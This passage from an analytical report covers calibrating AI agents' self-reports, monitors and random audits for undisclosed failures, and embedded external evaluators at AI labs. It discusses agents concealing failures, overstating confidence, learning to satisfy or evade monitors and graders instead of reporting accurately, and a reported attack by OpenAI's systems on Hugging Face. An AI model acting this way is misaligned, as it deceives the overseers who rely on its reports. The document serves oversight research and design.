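The auditor could test the effect of names without knowing who would repay because the true answer is the same for both versions and cancels out when they are compared. Any bias that affects both versions equally also cancels out. If the loan model is too strict with everyone, changing names won't reveal it. If the coding agent overstates its chances by 20 points on every patch, rewording the task or changing the programmer's name won't reveal that either.

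Some shared biases break the rules of probability. Suppose a model is asked about three possible causes of a crash, each in a separate conversation, and gives each one a 60% chance of being the only cause. These add up to 180%, so at least some of them are too high. But an agent that gives a patch a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of failing is consistent, even if only 70% of such patches work.

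Automated searches can find biases that no person suspected, as the results for formal tone and Spanish show. But they depend on a model to suggest the right feature, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't test a feature that is never proposed. The suggestions also vary between runs. In five runs on the same model and loan data, the system found a gender bias every time but a preference for fluent English only four times. If the model suggesting features has the same blind spots as the model under test, more runs may not help.

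A developer can sometimes create labels by planting a fact. For example, they could delete a configuration file from a copy of a project, have the agent work on that copy, and check whether its summary mentions the missing file. The developer knows what the summary should contain because they caused the problem. But this works only for omissions that someone thinks to test for.

To find a bias that is the same in every version of a case, someone has to compare reports with what happened. If the programmer ran good tests on 100 patches chosen at random, the gap between 90% and 70% would show up whether or not anyone suspected it. The same approach could miss the loan bias, because even with complete repayment records, the recommendations could look accurate on average while favouring one group of names. The bank would see the difference only if it sorted the results by name.

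## Which corrections survive new models, new tasks and changed incentives

A hundred tested patches show the programmer how overconfident the agent was when it wrote them. Every correction relies on such past evidence. A Platt map is fitted to an earlier bias, a warning describes a bias someone noticed in an earlier model, and a training reward counteracts errors the model made during training. But the bias can change when a developer releases a new model, when the agent takes on different work, or when training starts to reward different reports. The old correction may then be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

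### A forecasting correction that stopped working

In 2025, Bridgewater improved its forecasts by using a √3 map to move them away from 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same map to forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the map worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

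The model, the search tool and the questions all differed from those in the earlier success, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It may also matter that Bridgewater applied the map to an average of ten forecasts, whereas Yuan and colleagues apparently applied it to single forecasts. Averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle, so a single forecast may need less stretching. The map turns 70% into 81%, which helps only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

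The map also made contradictions worse. GPT-5.1 often gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that didn't add up to 100%. If it gave 60% to both, the map would raise each to 67% and the total from 120% to 134%. The average squared error in the totals rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

For their own corrector, Yuan and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen3.6, on about a year of earlier ForecastBench questions and outcomes. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. GPT-5.1 produced a forecast and a rationale for the original question and each related one. The trained Qwen3.6 took the whole set as input and produced new probabilities. In the table, a negative change is an improvement.

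| Correction | Uses the forecaster's reasoning | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained outside model | Yes | −9.3% |
| Same outside model, trained without the reasoning | No | −2.7% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasoning | Yes | −5.8% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | No | +4.0% |
| Average of ten forecasts | No | −6.6% |
| √3 map | No | +1.7% |

The trained model gained much more when it could read the reasoning, which might show, for example, that a 70% forecast is based on a single old article.

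Two of these corrections are also a form of self-correction, because GPT-5.1 reviewed its own forecasts in a new conversation. It improved the forecasts when it was given its earlier reasoning and made them worse when it wasn't. But the instructions also differed. Without the reasoning, GPT-5.1 had to make every set of forecasts perfectly consistent, and it made them less accurate in doing so.

The trained corrector's lead in accuracy over GPT-5.1 with the reasoning, and over the average of ten forecasts, could be due to chance. The corrector also learned from a year of outcomes, while the √3 map used none. A Platt map fitted on the same outcomes would have been a fairer comparison, though it probably wouldn't have gained much, since the version trained without the reasoning could have learned such a map and it improved the score by only 2.7%. The trained corrector worked on questions released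 after its training data, but Yuan and colleagues tested it only on GPT-5.1's forecasts.

### Models that guess at different rates

Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know.

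According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

By giving a definite answer, a model reports that it knows, and these rates affect how reliable that report is. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions, so about 93% of its definite answers were right. Judging from the firm's scores, Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, about 65%, but gave wrong answers to half of the rest, so about 79% of its definite answers were right. A recalibrator fitted on Carbon's answers would therefore overestimate the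 accuracy of Claude's definite answers by about 14 percentage points.

The rate can also change sharply between releases from one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed some easy questions from the test in October, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both versions, so the later rise to 59% probably reflects a change in the model. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon even though accuracy improved by ten points, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will guess less.

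Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly. On the other half, the first model gives a wrong answer 92% of the time and the second 51% of the time, and otherwise they decline to answer. About 52% of the first model's answers are then right, compared with 66% of the second's. A developer who switched from the first model to the second but still treated each answer as 52% likely to be right would underestimate the new model's accuracy by 14 points.

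Similarly, a prompt telling the model to admit ignorance more often might suit GPT-6.2 Astra but could make Gemini 4 Argon withhold answers it would have got right.

### Old corrections on new tasks

A correction can also fail when the model stays the same but the task changes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had 13 models estimate the chance that answers were correct on eight kinds of task, including maths, summaries and code. They fitted corrections on one kind of task and applied them to another, for 1,176 transfers. On their measure of how often a correction does harm, Platt maps from the old task scored 0.34, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task scored 0.09.

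The two methods differ in more than their labels, since temperature scaling fits only one number. Most of the judges were small open models, and each test used only 24 answers. But the result suggests that a developer can repair a recalibration map with very few labels, as long as they come from the new task.

It is harder to tell whether the old map still works. Comparing the model's accuracy on the two tasks can miss the problem, because accuracy can stay the same while calibration fails. Suppose a judge gives a 90% chance to half the answers and 50% to the rest, and both figures are correct. On a new task, the answers rated 90% are right half the time and those rated 50% are right 90% of the time. Accuracy is still 70%, but every estimate is off by 40 points. In Afrin and Shihab's data, differences in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with how badly a map transferred, and 0.09 when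 another model had written the answers.

Afrin and Shihab also designed a statistical test that rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed a set limit. Even with 1,024 labels, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure. A developer with a few labels would do better to fit a new map than to try to prove that the old one has failed.

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels or further assumptions. Two tasks could have the same questions and the same stated confidence, but with answers that are always right in one and right half the time in the other. Without labels, a recalibrator has to return the same number for both, and any number will be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

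Several methods try to avoid labels by making assumptions. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *SupportCal* that training a raw language model to be an assistant often makes it more overconfident. They use the raw model as a reference for correcting the assistant, which works only to the extent that the raw model is reliable. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) corrects stated confidence using a probe, but still needs labels from the new task to check whether the correction helps.

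That check is worthwhile because a learned correction can do worse than none. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from how often a model's answers agree. When the researchers moved the method from one set of maths problems to another, one version was less accurate than the model's uncorrected probabilities. Another version, which learned the first step of the correction differently, performed best in the same test.

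Training calibration into the model doesn't avoid the problem. The combined reward left a much larger calibration error on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that training on one subject may not carry over to another. It proposes that the model keep adapting on the new task without labels. This improved both accuracy and confidence in its experiments, but Afrin and Shihab's proof shows that such improvement can't be guaranteed.

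Outside models that read another model's work have had mixed results. The Generalized Correctness Model predicted an unfamiliar model's errors well, but the outside critic in the judge study often did harm on biases it hadn't been trained to detect. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence model alongside a reasoning model. When the researchers paired the confidence model with versions of the reasoning model from other stages of training, its calibration error stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. The confidence model was less reliable on later versions of a model trained with the combined reward.

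*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested an outside predictor that follows a coding agent's steps and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. On agents missing from its training data, the predictor's errors were usually similar from one agent to another, with two persistent exceptions. Even after correction for each agent's overall success rate, its confidence was typically off by about 14 points when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, and by 11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

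An average over all ten agents would have hidden these two errors, so a developer should check the predictor on each new agent. Cao could not confirm either error on a second benchmark, so the developer may also have to check the predictor on each new type of work.

### Correcting a bias that has already gone

A recalibrator can do the most damage after the developer has fixed the model. Suppose the developer trains the agent to state its confidence accurately, so it now gives 70% to patches that have a 70% chance of working. The programmer doesn't know about the update and keeps the old Platt map, which subtracts 1.35 from the log-odds. The map therefore lowers a correct 70%, with log-odds of 0.85, to 38%, with log-odds of −0.50.

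The table shows what happens if the update removes none, half or all of the agent's overconfidence. The true success rate is 70% in every row.

| Agent's stated confidence | After the old map | Brier score without the map | Brier score with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 51% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 38% | 0.21 | 0.31 |

With the old map, the repaired agent scores worse than the overconfident agent did with no correction. The map lowers 90% by 20 points but 80% by 29, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is near the middle of the scale. In this example, the map is worse than no correction once the agent's stated confidence falls below about 83%, when only a third of its overconfidence has gone.

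The same double correction can happen without a model update. A company might add a warning about overconfidence to its coding product while a customer continues to discount the agent's estimates. Each correction could work well alone, but together they would make the estimates too low.

In this case, the programmer could notice the change without any labels, because the agent's average stated confidence would drop from 90% to 70%. If the agent instead got better at fixing bugs but kept stating 90%, the programmer could tell that the map was out of date only by checking outcomes.

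An instruction to list every obstacle is less likely than the external recalibrator's map to correct the same bias twice. If a new version of the agent already mentions an obstacle, such as a missing configuration file, the instruction changes little. The agent follows it by reporting facts from the current job, whereas the map subtracts a fixed amount based on previous jobs.

### Subtracting a bias when the motive is unknown

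Investors face a similar problem when they read company accounts, because managers may exaggerate their firms' earnings. Fischer and Verrecchia modelled this in a 2000 paper called "Reporting Bias", and Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out the equations. A manager knows the earnings *e* and reports *r* = *e* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Investors see only the report and use it to set the share price:

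*P* = *α* + *βr*

The number *β* is how much the price rises for each extra unit of reported earnings. The manager's motive, *x*, is how much they gain from a higher price, and it is negative if they want a lower one. Bias also has a cost, *cb*²/2, such as the risk of a penalty. Since a bias of *b* changes the price by *βb*, the manager chooses *b* to maximise

*xβb* − *cb*²/2

The best choice is *b* = *βx*/*c*. Managers exaggerate more if they care more about the price, if investors respond more strongly to reports, or if bias costs less.

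Investors who know the manager's motive, *x*, can calculate the bias and subtract it exactly. The manager still exaggerates, because investors will subtract the expected amount even from an honest report, but nobody is misled. If investors know only the average motive, they can subtract only the average bias. The remaining bias varies from manager to manager, and investors can't distinguish it from a real difference in earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain that investors can't remove the bias when they know a manager's incentives only imprecisely.

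Investors therefore give every report less weight:

*β* = *σᵥ*² / (*σᵥ*² + *σₙ*² + (*β*/*c*)²*σₓ*²)

Here *σᵥ*² is the variance in firms' value, *σₙ*² is the error in earnings as a measure of that value, and *σₓ*² is the uncertainty about the motive. Suppose *σᵥ*² and *c* are both 1 and earnings measure value perfectly, so *σₙ*² is 0. If investors know the motive, *β* is 1 and the report reveals the firm's value exactly. If *σₓ*² is 4, *β* falls to 0.5 and half of the uncertainty about the firm's value remains. Doubling *c* then raises *β* to 0.68, so a higher cost of bias makes reports more informative even when investors don't know the motive.

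Training can reinforce whichever reports earn more reward, so the comparison with a manager is useful even if a language model doesn't plan like one. Suppose the coding agent overstates its chances of success by 30 percentage points on jobs that resemble those graded by people who like confident answers, and by 10 points on others. If the two types of job are equally common and the programmer can't tell them apart, the best fixed correction is to subtract 20 points. Each corrected estimate is still off by 10 points, which adds 0.01 to the Brier score.

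Knowing how a developer trained a model may not be enough to predict how it will report, because failure disclosure varied widely between nearly identical training runs. But training for honest reports in effect increases the penalty for bias, which also makes outside correction easier.

The correction itself can also change the agent's incentives. Suppose the developer rewards the agent for having a high confidence score once the Platt map has been applied. To get a corrected score of 90%, the agent has to state about 97%, and training will push it to do so even for patches with a 70% chance of working. The developer could fit a new map that turns 97% into 70%, but further training would then push the stated number higher. Eventually the agent would state nearly 100% for every patch, and no map could recover which patches were more likely to work.

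Rewarding accuracy is safer, but the developer has to score the agent's raw report rather than the corrected one. If the developer applies the Brier score to the corrected report, an agent with a 70% chance of success does best by stating 90%, because the recalibration map will turn that into 70%. The corrected reports are accurate, but the agent has learned to be overconfident by exactly the amount the map removes. Anyone who uses the agent without the map will get the inflated number.

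Training a model against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor rather than to report accurately. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. For stated confidence, the developer can avoid this problem by rewarding the accuracy of the model's original confidence estimate and fitting the recalibration map only after training ends.

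## What each approach asks of oversight

Keeping the recalibration map out of training protects the agent's incentives, but the overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for relying on the agent's reports, still has to collect outcomes, refit the map and notice when it stops working. The other remedies also require work from the overseer.

| Approach | What the overseer provides | What the overseer takes on trust |
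|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The name of the bias, or a checklist, and a fresh context | The model can recognise the error and will adjust for it |
| Training for accurate reports | A reward for honesty, and tests of disclosure after every training run | Honesty in the tests carries over to real work |
| Recalibration | Labels, a record of the raw reports, and a new fit for each model | New reports resemble the old ones |
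| Monitoring | Access to the logs, and a monitor whose errors differ from the model's | The monitor notices what the model leaves out |

The programmer's system should store the agent's original 90% along with the corrected 70%. Without the original figures, nobody can refit the map later or see that the agent's reports have changed. The system should also record which version of the agent wrote each report.

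### A combined design

The approaches catch different failures, so a developer can use them together. Suppose the coding agent reports on 1,000 tasks (the numbers are invented). Its work is sound on 900 and fails on 100. The agent, trained to admit failures, discloses 60 of them. A monitor then compares the log with the summary for each of the other 940 tasks, which include the 40 undisclosed failures.

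A good monitor catches 70% of the 40 undisclosed failures and misses 12, while one that shares the agent's blind spots catches 30% and misses 28. Either monitor also flags 5% of the 900 sound reports, which gives a person 45 extra reports to review.

| | Monitor with different errors | Monitor with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the agent discloses | 60 | 60 |
| Undisclosed failures caught | 28 | 12 |
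| Undisclosed failures missed | 12 | 28 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 38% | 21% |

An ordinary test might not reveal which monitor is better. Suppose the developer also shows the weaker monitor the other 60 reports, with the admissions removed, and it catches 58 of those failures. It has then caught 70 of the 100 failures overall, although it catches only 30% of the ones that the agent doesn't disclose. The developer should therefore measure the catch rate on undisclosed failures alone.

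The agent's own honesty matters as much as the monitor. In the 20 nearly identical training runs by Feng and colleagues, disclosure ranged from 26% to 90%. If the good monitor still caught 70% of undisclosed failures, it would miss about 22 of every 100 failures at the low end and three at the high end. A developer who tested disclosure on one run and released the model from another could badly misjudge how many failures get through.

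### Estimating the failures that nobody found

In practice, the programmer doesn't know that the good monitor missed 12 failures. One way to find out is to audit a random sample of the reports that look clean. With the good monitor, 867 reports contain no admission and have no flag. The programmer picks 200 of them at random, checks each against the log, tests the patch more thoroughly, and finds three hidden failures. The estimated total is

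3/200 × 867 = 13

Together with the 28 that the monitor caught, that makes about 41 undisclosed failures, of which the monitor missed 32%.

With only three failures to base the estimate on, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 34 missed failures, so this audit can't distinguish the good monitor from the weak one. If five batches of 1,000 tasks gave the same result, the estimate would still be 13 per batch, but the interval would narrow to roughly 8 to 21, which excludes the weak monitor's 28.

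Audits also supply labels for recalibration, and they correct a bias in the labels the programmer already has. A person reviews 133 reports because of an admission or a flag, and 88 of those (66%) concern real failures. A map fitted only on those reports would reflect a 66% failure rate, when the agent's true rate is 10%. Each audited report represents about 4.3 clean-looking reports (867/200), so the programmer gives it that weight in the fit and gives each of the 133 a weight of one. The weighted failure rate is then about 10.1%.

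The scheme requires a person to check 333 of the 1,000 reports in total. A programmer who can't check that many could audit 50 per batch and wait longer for a precise estimate.

### Whether readers see the raw report

Once a recalibration map exists, the programmer's tools can display the agent's 90%, the corrected 70%, or both. The corrected figure is more accurate, but a programmer who sees both may average them to 80%. If the true rate is 70%, using 80% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22, which loses a quarter of the map's improvement over the agent's 90%.

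Showing only the corrected figure hides the recalibration map's errors. If an update fixes the agent's overconfidence but the old map still turns an accurate 70% into 38%, a reader who sees only the 38% will blame the agent. A sensible compromise is to show the corrected figure to the person deciding whether to accept a patch, and both figures to whoever maintains the map.

The original wording of a written summary is itself evidence. If a corrector adds the missing configuration file to the agent's summary without marking the change, the reader learns about the file but not that the agent left it out. A note beside the original text would convey both.

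### Whether to train on what the monitor finds

The 28 failures that the monitor caught are examples of the behaviour the developer wants to eliminate, and such examples are hard to get any other way. If the developer never trains on them, the agent will probably keep hiding similar failures in every batch.

The objection is that the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to disclose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, describe the general problem that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One of their examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed how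 the car ran during them.

Suppose the developer trains the agent on the monitor's findings, and the number of hidden failures the monitor catches falls from 28 to 5 per batch. If the number of failures the agent admits rises from 60 to 83, the training has probably worked. If it stays at 60, the agent may be failing less often or hiding its failures better. The monitor can't distinguish between the two, but random audits can, as long as the developer keeps their results out of training. The agent also can't recognise an audit while it works, because the programmer draws the sample from ordinary work the agent has already finished.

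A developer could therefore train on one monitor's findings and reserve a second monitor and the audits for measurement. Even reserved checks lose some value if the developer keeps retraining until the results look good, because that selects for agents that pass the checks.

### Whether an admission should cost anything

OpenAI's confession training lets the model keep the reward for its answer no matter what it confesses, because penalizing confessions would encourage it to hide failures. The argument for a penalty is that an agent has little incentive to stop taking shortcuts if it loses no reward by confessing to them, and a confession doesn't fix the bad patch the user received.

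A developer could try to satisfy both sides by penalising admissions less than concealment. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each failure it admits and 10 points for each hidden failure that the monitor catches. With the good monitor, the agent loses 7 points on average when it hides a failure, so it does better by admitting it. With the weak monitor, it loses only 3 points on average by hiding a failure, so it learns to hide them.

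The right penalty therefore depends on the monitor's catch rate, which the developer may know only roughly and which will fall if the agent learns to evade the monitor. When the rate is low or uncertain, it is safer not to penalise admissions and to penalise only the failure itself, through the task reward.

### Who checks the recalibrator

The developer is well placed to check its own map because it has the raw reports and knows when the model changes. But it also benefits from a map that makes its agent look reliable. A customer or outside auditor has less reason to overstate the agent's reliability, but usually has fewer reports and may not know when the model is updated.

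Gasser and colleagues recommend regular independent reviews of the measuring instruments by several evaluators with different incentives. They also propose sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone revalidates it. A Platt map could likewise expire whenever the developer releases a new version of the agent. Gasser and colleagues cite a partial precedent in US rules for medical devices that use AI, which require a plan stating in advance how the system may change and how to validate the changes.

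Their essay proposes these measures but doesn't test them. Every extra reviewer adds cost and may need checking too. For stated confidence, though, the chain of reviewers can be short, because anyone with a new random sample of tested patches can compare the map's figures with the results.

### Human reviewers and wrong answers

The combined design assumes that the people who review reports reach the right verdict. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check a model's answers in subjects they don't know. They gave each of 106 UK freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

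Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants without the list scored 74% and those with it scored 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without doing any research.

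Research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. People who weighed good evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer. The comments suggest that many participants treated finding no contrary evidence as support. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded the AI must be correct.

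Seeing the model's answer first may explain only part of this. Every participant saw it, so the experiment can't separate its influence from the difficulty of researching surgery or evidence law as an outsider. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 questions. Expert reviewers might have caught more of its errors.

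Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the result also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model when you don't, which adds nothing once the model knows everything you do.

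In the combined design, if the reviewer wrongly cleared seven of the 28 real failures that the monitor flagged, the number of missed failures would rise from 12 to 19. To reduce that risk, the reviewer could read the log and note any obstacles before opening the agent's summary. The programmer could also mix the 73 flagged reports with the 200 random ones, so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones the monitor flagged.

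### Companies reporting on their own models

Readers of AI companies' reports about their own models are in a similar position to the programmer. The company has seen the evidence and benefits from a favourable account, while the public mostly sees the summary. In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate of just under two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible.

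METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". One case can't show that a company's reports are consistently biased in one direction, just as one patch can't show that an agent is overconfident. Showing a consistent bias would take many reports and outside evidence to compare them with.

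Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

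Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company can't release all its safety evidence because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

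METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to publish their overall conclusions about risk and to state where redactions mattered. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, found no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. The Anthropic assessment may have been redacted more heavily because details of how a company speeds up its research are useful to competitors.

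OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

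Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, for which Transluce takes no payment. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning, including that of at least one model used only inside OpenAI, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

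In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to the narrow scope, the lack of access to internal Slack messages and the limits on talking to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Evaluators can learn about problems they didn't know to look for by talking to employees, much as a checklist can alert a model to a bias. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

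The companies have a reason to protect trade secrets, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that these can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. A right to disclose redactions helps because readers learn that something is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion.

The companies also choose their own evaluators, which is a little like a coding agent choosing its own monitor, and they can influence the sample by deciding which material the evaluators see. METR's planned work at OpenAI is closer to a random audit. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run and sample from the run's records, including those of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. If METR draws some of those samples at random, it can estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors missed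 in that run, but not in runs it can't see.
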